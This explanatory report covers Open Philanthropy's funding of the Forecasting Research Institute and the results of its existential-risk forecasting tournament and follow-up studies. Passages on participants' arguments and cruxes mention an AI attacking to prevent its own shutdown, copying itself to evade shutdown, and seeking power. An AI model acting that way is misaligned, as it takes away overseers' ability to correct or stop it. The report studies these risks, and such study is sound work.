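# Open Philanthropy's Funding of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

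## The funder, the institute and the grants

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a nonprofit that studies how people predict future events and how to make their predictions more accurate. It also collects forecasts on subjects such as artificial intelligence, biological weapons and nuclear war. The psychologist Philip Tetlock founded it in 2022 with Josh Rosenberg and others. By 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had recommended about $18.3 million for FRI, in addition to $275,000 for planning work that Tetlock's team at the University of Pennsylvania did before the institute existed.

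The best-known product of this work is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. An existential risk is a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The organisers asked 169 people, some specialists and some generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely such disasters were. The generalists thought extinction from AI was far less likely than the specialists did.

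Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after all the grants described here. It explained that journalists had mistaken it for part of OpenAI and that some applicants had confused it with the Open Society Foundations. It also wanted to work with more donors besides Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which has supplied most of its money. Because of this arrangement, the money is listed in the grant records as "recommended" by Open Philanthropy, which chose the projects. Good Ventures lists the same grants in its own database.

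### Tetlock and the superforecasters

Tetlock's research depends on scoring forecasts against what happened. This requires a series of numerical probabilities, because a phrase like "a serious possibility" can't be marked right or wrong. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 on that question if it happened and 0.64 if it did not. The Brier score is also a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

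In 2011 Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting contest on geopolitical and economic questions, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. They recruited volunteers online and put the top 2%, the "superforecasters", in teams. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), Tetlock and Mellers won easily in a field of more than 25,000 forecasters and beat even the intelligence analysts. Tetlock concluded that a forecaster's habits of mind, such as being ready to revise a view when the facts change, matter more than expertise.

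Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, disputes the claim about the analysts. In a 2024 comment on the post in which Benjamin Tereick of Open Philanthropy launched its forecasting programme, he wrote that a review by the research group Arb had debunked it. The evidence that superforecasters beat ordinary forecasters is stronger. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives error scores of 0.146 for superforecasters' pooled forecasts and 0.195 for other people's. It also points to two limits: superforecasters are a small fraction of a group that volunteered for forecasting contests, and contest questions are far tidier than the problems governments face.

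Both limits matter for existential risk. A more basic limit is that superforecasters earned the title on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and no one has a track record of forecasting human extinction. It also isn't practical to wait until 2100 to find out whose probability was better.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed a way around this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a superforecaster, and Pavel Atanasov is a decision psychologist who had worked with Tetlock. The plan starts with early warning indicators, which are events a few years off that would make a distant disaster look more or less likely. The indicators in a good set correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with one another, so each adds new information. Forecasts of the indicators can be scored in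 the ordinary way.

They proposed "reciprocal scoring" for the distant outcome itself. The organisers randomly split a pool of proven forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the median (the middle estimate) of another team's forecasts. That median is available within days. This method measures *intersubjective* accuracy, which is skill at predicting other people's judgments, as a stand-in for accuracy about the world. They hoped that a team that cannot see or collude with its counterpart would do best by working out the true answer, because the other careful forecasters would be trying to do the same.

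Two teams of similar people can agree with each other and both be wrong. Karger and colleagues conceded that the method is a "silver standard" and argued that it should be trusted only where it reduces noise or bias in the estimates or predicts things that can be checked. They expected the best performers in such tournaments to be people who update quickly on near-term events, rather than people who can see decades ahead. They thought even a planning horizon of one to five years would justify the effort.

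### Who paid for the tournament

Open Philanthropy paid for much of what followed the XPT, but the record is mixed on whether it paid for the tournament itself. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* describes the $275,000 grant of October 2021 as money for "a detailed plan for a possible large-scale forecasting tournament". Open Philanthropy did not specify which tournament.

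Money to run one came from elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund was a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where donations do the most good. In the fund's payout report, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *July 2021*, listed a grant to Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock for existential risk forecasting tournaments. The budget was $572,000. The fund paid $200,000 of it and another donor, whom the report does not name, paid $372,000. So whoever that donor was, Open Philanthropy was at most one payer among several. (The two funders were not strangers, though. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund and wrote up the grant, worked at Open Philanthropy, and stressed that the views in the write-up were personal.)

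Bergal thought the best existing estimates of existential risk were probably those in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Bergal's main reason for the grant was that outsiders might take numbers from a tournament with Tetlock's name on it more seriously than Ord's. Bergal also noticed that the three organisers knew more about forecasting than about existential risk, and so asked Max Daniel to check in with them regularly and introduce them to people in the existential risk field.

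Members of Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs pledge to give money away, paid for the 2022 planning paper. The charity had evaluated Tetlock's work in November 2020, as it recounts in *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk*.

In the spring of 2022, Tetlock's team advertised for participants in the tournament under an earlier name. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* described teams of superforecasters and specialists who would work on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war, over horizons from under three years to more than thirty. Forecasting ran from June to October.

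FRI announced its founding only after that, in December 2022, naming a core team of Tetlock, Rosenberg, Karger, Michael Page, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs. It described earlier forecasting research as a proof of concept, done in clean experimental conditions. It aimed to fill gaps in the science, such as how to handle very low probabilities and outcomes that no one will observe for decades, and to make forecasts useful to decision-makers. It planned a quick test for spotting accurate forecasters, "conditional trees" that link near-term AI developments to long-run danger, and audits to help organisations find the disagreements that matter to their choices. It also promised to analyse the "recently completed" XPT.

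Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to FRI in the same month. The tournament was over by then, but FRI did not publish the results until July 2023. Open Philanthropy was therefore backing Tetlock's record and a research agenda rather than published results, though it perhaps had some private knowledge of how the tournament had gone.

### The grants

The table combines the records of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The entries for December 2022 and February 2025 each cover two grants.

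| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $275,000 | Planning a possible large forecasting tournament (to the University of Pennsylvania) |
| December 2022 | $6,305,675 over three years | Advancing the science of forecasting; a new forecasting platform; tests of forecasting techniques |
| March 2023 | $150,000 | Bringing together forecasters who disagree about existential risk from AI |
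| September 2023 | $75,000 | Prize for the XPT write-up |
| April 2024 | $125,000 | Defining and forecasting "red-line" evaluations of advanced AI |
| April 2024 | $100,000 | A benchmark of how well language models forecast |
| October 2024 | $358,850 | Defining and forecasting "tripwire" capability evaluations of advanced AI |
| October 2024 | $1,071,000 over two years | A panel of AI experts to forecast AI progress |
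| By 2025 | $60,000 | Analysing accuracy in data from large forecasting competitions |
| February 2025 | $10,080,000 over three years | General support: the science of forecasting and its use in high-stakes policy |
| **Total** | **$18,600,525** | |

Two entries make up 88% of the total. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* dates the first to December 2022 and notes that the amount changed in June 2023, but doesn't give the original figure. The second is more than 50% larger and came a little over two years after the first.

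The total excludes Open Philanthropy's earlier grants for Tetlock's work. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* records a grant of $500,000 in March 2016. Another $1,550,000 went to "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster", a Tetlock project on collaborative reasoning. Including these two grants brings the total to about $20.7 million.

Five of the smaller grants, worth $1.8 million together, came under Open Philanthropy's work on risks from advanced AI rather than forecasting. The earliest followed directly from the tournament. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project* describes a plan to have superforecasters and AI specialists discuss their disagreement about AI risk and identify the arguments behind it. The April 2024 benchmark was a collaboration with computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory, and Open Philanthropy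 funded it through a call for tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks.

The "red line" and "tripwire" projects dealt with a related problem. A developer might promise to stop, or to add safeguards, once a model has some dangerous capability, but the promise means little until someone defines that capability precisely enough to test for it. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Red-line Evaluations* grant funded FRI for three months to write such definitions and forecast the results. The larger tripwire grant followed six months later.

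The purpose of the expert panel seems to have widened. In an earlier version of the record, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Initiative — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, the experts were to forecast "potentially harmful AI capabilities" and development milestones. In the later version, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, they were to forecast capabilities, adoption, economic impacts "and other topics". Both versions list the same grant amount.

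### A programme of its own, and the reasons for it

For years Open Philanthropy had no separate budget for forecasting. Its AI governance team, led by Luke Muehlhauser, handled forecasting alongside its main work on how governments and companies should manage AI. For example, Open Philanthropy names Muehlhauser as the investigator on a $121,124 contract with the forecasting company Hypermind for a tournament on AI development.

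Tereick, who had worked on forecasts of existential risk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, joined Open Philanthropy in August 2023 to lead the forecasting grants. Javier Prieto then moved full-time from Muehlhauser's team to the forecasting programme. Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, announced forecasting as an official focus area in February 2024, with a staff of two. The programme stayed inside the portfolio for global catastrophic risks, and the same two people also ran Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting. Tereick said it was unclear which kinds of project would be most useful and expected to try several. The programme later became the Forecasting Fund, which the funder began winding down in February 2026, according to a notice in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*.

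Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* justifies the programme publicly by arguing that officials and managers usually rely on vague assessments of the future, so that after a war or a pandemic nobody can tell whether the responsible institutions should have seen it coming. Probabilities leave a record, and Tetlock's research had shown that selecting good forecasters, training them and pooling their answers makes that record better. The argument is reasonable for elections and geopolitical crises, where Tetlock's evidence comes from, but more speculative for existential risk. Open Philanthropy seems to have recognised this, since the $10 million award funds research into "the methodological challenges of existential risk forecasts" as well as estimates of the risks and a search for early warning signals.

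Open Philanthropy also wanted forecasts for its own funding decisions, because dividing money among AI safety, biosecurity and other causes requires some view of how big each danger is. When a commenter on the launch announcement guessed that this was the main reason, Tereick replied that it was "part of the motivation for past grants" and would play an important role in future ones. Tereick also put forecasting at about 1% of Open Philanthropy's total spending and said that share was unlikely to change dramatically.

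That confirmation came in a comment thread, and the brief formal grant records contain nothing like it. The entry for the first $6.3 million is four sentences long, one of which reports the change in the amount, and Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes $10,080,000 in funding in three. Neither names the staff member who investigated the grant or explains how the money is divided between the two awards it covers. Both also lack a budget, the case against the grant, and a description of what success would look like. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers often write down predictions about how a grant will turn out, which would be especially apt for a forecasting institute, but these records contain none.

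Open Philanthropy gave more of its reasons in the entry for its 2016 grant to Tetlock, which was a twentieth the size of the latest award. It said that several of its staff followed Tetlock's research, that they judged the track record "compelling", and that Tetlock was looking for money because the previous project had ended. The entry for the 2025 award does not mention the XPT's results, which by then had been public for a year and a half.

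## The 2022 tournament: design, results and objections

Tetlock, Karger and their colleagues wanted the XPT to produce comparable estimates of the main threats to humanity and to test whether people who disagreed about those threats could change one another's minds. The only earlier estimates were in Ord's table, a quick conference survey and some scattered papers that each defined disaster differently. In a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger said that the team spent about six months on definitions. They defined a "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

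### Recruitment, stages and payments

To find experts, the organisers wrote to existential risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts independently sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled any disagreements. The organisers chose 80 experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 "general" experts on long-run risks. AI got the most places because it had the most questions. The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters through personal messages and the superforecasters' own online forum.

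Some of FRI's web pages give these numbers the other way round. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, for example, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. That can't be right, because the full report's breakdown of the experts adds up to 80, and 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI catastrophe and extinction, according to a table that Rose Hadshar published with FRI.

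All participants forecast the major risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024, and could choose to answer the rest. The organisers asked about the chance of a catastrophic pandemic only in a survey afterwards, because their funders worried that discussing it could give someone dangerous ideas.

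The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their numbers in writing throughout, producing more than five million words.

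The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on the accuracy of the short-run forecasts under a proper scoring rule. To reward persuasion, they also paid cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. For outcomes after 2030, they used intersubjective scoring, in which participants gave their own estimates and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would each say.

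Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 2% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100. Ana predicts that the median superforecaster will say 0.5% and the median AI expert 4%. Ben predicts 3% and 10%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%. If the score is the distance in percentage points, Ana misses by 0.12 and 1, while Ben misses by 2.62 and 7, so Ana does better. Their own estimate of 2% doesn't affect the score.

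FRI has described the long-range forecasts as "incentivized", but in the interview Karger more carefully called people's own long-range estimates unincentivised. The report mostly uses those estimates. Nobody stood to gain or lose money on their own estimate for 2100, though the payments may have made participants think harder.

Karger had some evidence for the method from an earlier experiment, in which he and his co-authors gave 1,500 members of the public questions that would soon resolve. They paid 500 people for accuracy and another 500 for predicting what superforecasters would say, and gave the remaining 500 no incentive. The two incentivised groups did about equally well, and both beat the third. But it matters whom people have to predict. Karger pointed out that someone asked to guess a random New Yorker's view of a complicated question might just answer 50%.

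### What the two groups forecast

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

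For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that field. (Karger at one point in the interview gave 6% and 1% as the final figures for AI extinction, but those are the totals for all causes.)

Before the tournament, Karger thought experts might be more worried than superforecasters about everything, perhaps because experts handle small probabilities badly. The last row of the table counts against that, because the two groups agreed almost exactly where there is a long historical record to work from.

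How much more the experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI than about nuclear war depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* uses percentage points when it describes the groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The ratios for extinction are similar, with the experts' figure about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Ratios matter for someone multiplying a probability by the damage a disaster would do, while percentage points matter more for someone who wants to keep a risk below, say, 5%.

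The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates for AI is much larger over shorter periods. Superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 at one in a million (0.0001%), while the experts' estimate was 200 times as high, at 0.02%. For 2050, the superforecasters' estimate was 0.03% and the experts' was 1.1%.

The groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, to exist in 2046, and the superforecasters in 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%. Karger thought this difference reflected a key reason for the disagreement about risk.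 Superforecasters expected regulation and gradual adoption to slow the effects of a powerful technology, and the experts were less sure of that.

A survey after the tournament supports this reading. Participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants took the survey.) So disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains part of the gap, but the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'.

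In the team discussions, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to keep AI away from critical systems. The more worried participants replied that people would hand over control because the gains in efficiency would be too great to resist, and that an AI might attack to prevent its own shutdown. They also thought AI systems might improve themselves so quickly that people would have little time to react.

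Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe. Yet when FRI asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only in the survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in a world with no existing spending.

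### Who gave the lower estimates

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks. Karger suggested that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. They might also think the risks are connected, for instance because AI could make biological weapons easier to build. But the same pattern would appear if some people were just gloomier than others, and Karger conceded that he couldn't tell from the data which explanation was right.

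The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, this supports the lower estimates of risk.

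One reason for caution is that the top fifth of AI experts was five people. Another is that superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. As Hadshar noted, superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know what their friends think.

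### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of argument, with cash prizes for persuasion, changed the forecasts little, and Karger called persuasion "largely a wash." The clearest change was in forecasts of human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The experts' median fell from 6% in the private forecasts at the start to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. The change is statistically significant by the usual test if the forecasts are treated as independent, which they weren't. Karger put little weight on it, partly because news about AI safety during the tournament may have reassured the experts.

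Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the report. Ideally rational people who pooled their evidence should have moved towards each other, but real people often look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and they have less reason to stop when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

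The first of those findings has a more charitable explanation. Karger pointed out in the interview that an exponential curve looks almost flat at first, so someone who expects AI progress to take off later could make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Misjudging other people's views is stronger evidence of bias, but it doesn't show that the worried participants were wrong about AI.

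### Objections to the tournament

Many critics focused on who the experts were. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement has long treated AI as a leading threat. Karger agreed that the experts were a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project, and that they were probably younger than most people would expect. He preferred the approach of Katja Grace's surveys at the research group AI Impacts, which start from a defined population of computer science authors.

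Karger defended the sample by saying that the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier studies. This is limited support, because some of the best-known earlier estimates, including Ord's, also come from effective altruists. His stronger point was that the selection could have worked in the opposite direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks weren't real and that forecasting them would be no fun, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

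Experts also dropped out far more often than superforecasters. Only 39 of the 80 experts finished (a 51% dropout rate), compared with 72 of the 89 superforecasters (19%). One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement argued that joining such a project was a much stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The commenter suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group.

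Karger called the dropout "a big problem" for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not for the overall estimates. People had given independent forecasts before anyone left, and those who stayed changed their forecasts little. Karger believed that those who left would not have changed theirs much either, but that is hard to check.

Participants complained about the debate. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. The same participant described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" whose notes were often hasty. Another said they had never had a conversation that changed minds in a slow comment thread and kept wanting to set up calls instead.

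Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In some, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would stall. Karger replied that critics can always say participants should have tried harder, and that no earlier study of these risks had got as much effort from both groups. Even so, Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. The XPT was a poor setting for resolving the disagreement, so the groups' failure to converge is weak evidence that it is impossible to resolve.

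The most troubling objection comes from FRI's own survey of the public. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the medians of the tournament's two groups. FRI then asked the same people again, this time showing them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their probabilities and requesting answers as odds ("1 in X"). The medians fell by a factor of more than half a million, to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes.

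The new numbers aren't obviously better. When FRI removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and picked a number that seemed to express it. But examples can also help. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to one in 70,000, much closer to the right answer of around one in 50,000.

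An FRI employee, speaking personally, doubted that experts and superforecasters would have shifted as much, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The forecasts give this some support, since both groups used numbers far below 1% where they thought it appropriate. A critic answered that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates a thousandfold. At the time of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI had not yet tried the experiment on either group.

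### Outside review and the journal version

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It later asked the AI model Claude to compare the reviewers' suggestions with the journal version. The result, *Deep Analysis*, is unverified, but it quotes passages from both versions of the paper.

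The reviewers questioned the choice of experts, the lack of training for participants and the methods for eliciting very small probabilities. They worried that showing participants earlier forecasts might have anchored them to those numbers. They also thought the confidence intervals failed to capture the real uncertainty. FRI's intervals show how precisely the data estimate a group's median, not how unsure each forecaster was or how far the whole group might be from the truth. A narrow interval around 0.38% is therefore no reason to think the risk is close to 0.38%.

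The paper came out in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025 and was 18 pages long, down from roughly 750 in the original report. It added shared data and code, and a comparison with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts anonymously over several rounds. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that letting participants identify themselves after the first stage may have been a mistake, since people find it easier to change their minds in private. According to the comparison of the two versions, the statistical methods stayed the same and the paper included less about dropout and rare events. It is unclear whether The Unjournal's reviews prompted any of the changes, because the journal's own reviewers may well have asked for the same ones.

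### How much weight to give each group

Karger did not say which group was right. Superforecasters have the better record, but experts may be the better guides if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it. Karger warned that an average of the two groups' forecasts could also be wrong, because both could be too high or both too low.

Karger also did not expect the short-run questions to settle much, because the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. The results therefore could not strongly favour either side. Karger did think that both groups' estimates of the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 would prove too low, and that the superforecasters' $35 million would be further off than the experts' $65 million. FRI later scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved and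 discussed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Karger advised running any calculation with both groups' numbers. The economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether the benefits of faster scientific progress outweigh the dangers of new technology, and the results depended heavily on which group's numbers he used. Karger thought a conclusion was fairly safe if it held at both 0.3% and 3%, and that people should be much less confident in one that didn't.

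## Follow-up studies and the first scored forecasts

The XPT did not establish why the two groups kept disagreeing about AI. When the results came out in July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that they might not have argued for long enough, since many participants might never have heard the arguments about AI extinction before. By then, FRI had already tested this idea in a study that Open Philanthropy paid for with its March 2023 grant.

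### Eight weeks of structured argument

The test was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. It ran through April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results the following year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

FRI recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasoning well. The other eleven were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists whom FRI expected to give a figure above 10%. FRI began its search for the concerned group with names from Open Philanthropy's staff. This partly answered the complaint that nobody in the XPT could argue the concerned side properly, but it also let the funder help choose one side of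 the debate.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than 1 million people alive or world output under $1 trillion a year. This definition is broader than the XPT's "extinction", so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, each between one sceptic and one concerned participant. The sceptics also read Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why this century may be the most important in history, and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

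By the end, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out. Although the sceptics' median rose, their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

One of the sceptics' main arguments in the XPT was that killing everyone would be very hard. To see how much this mattered, FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among those more concerned about AI, so the difficulty of killing everyone explains some of the gap between the groups, but far from all of it.

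Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement either. In a survey at the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments in roughly the terms the other side used. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that human survival requires many things to go right.

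### The search for cruxes

FRI wanted participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers they would expect to shift their estimates the most, in either direction. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030. Some cruxes would bring the two sides closer together, and others would push them further apart. A good crux has a reasonable chance of moving someone's estimate a long way. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7) must equal the original 25%, because someone who expected to become less worried on average should be less worried already.

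Rosenberg and colleagues rated a question like this at 5–10% of the value of asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of each group had a question at least that informative.

Participants and staff proposed about 250 ideas. FRI collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and longer forecasts on the four most promising. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. If years passed without such a finding, the concerned group would become slightly less worried. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction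 of about 5%.

That effect is small, but the sceptics' low starting estimates limit how large it could have been. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, since that alone would put the current estimate above 0.1%. FRI also asked about each crux separately, and several alarming discoveries together might move people much more than any one of them.

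The two groups mostly differed on which developments would change their forecasts. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal new technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Progress in many AI capabilities, though often debated, ranked low for both groups, so a sceptic could badly underestimate AI's progress, learn of the mistake, and still see little reason to change a forecast of extinction.

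The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. A good part of their disagreement is about how fast things will happen, since the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450.

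Readers drew different lessons from the stalemate. One commenter on FRI's post suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past will need a longer argument than someone who can point to the historical record. Another agreed, but replied that if a long argument can't move smart people with good predictive records, this is strong evidence that the argument isn't good enough. That reply depends on superforecasters' skill carrying over to AI, and by 2025 there was some evidence on that. (The project also led to a journal article by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.)

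### How the XPT's short-run forecasts turned out

In September 2025 FRI scored the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome, according to FRI.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
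| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The averages are simple means of the four rows (38.9 divided by 4 for the superforecasters and 98.5 divided by 4 for the experts). On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, though they still thought them unlikely. The experts had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but it came in July 2025. The four results aren't really independent tests, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them.

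Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that the experts did worse on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts made these errors, so the errors are no reason to distrust the AI experts on AI.

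The other reason is that a few AI questions have little effect on an average over 38 questions. If the Olympiad question is scored as a plain yes-or-no question with the Brier score, where 1 is the worst possible score, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84. That difference of 0.12 changes the 38-question average by about 0.003. The experts could therefore have a real advantage on AI, the subject on which the two groups disagreed most, and still tie overall.

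Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

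The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend.

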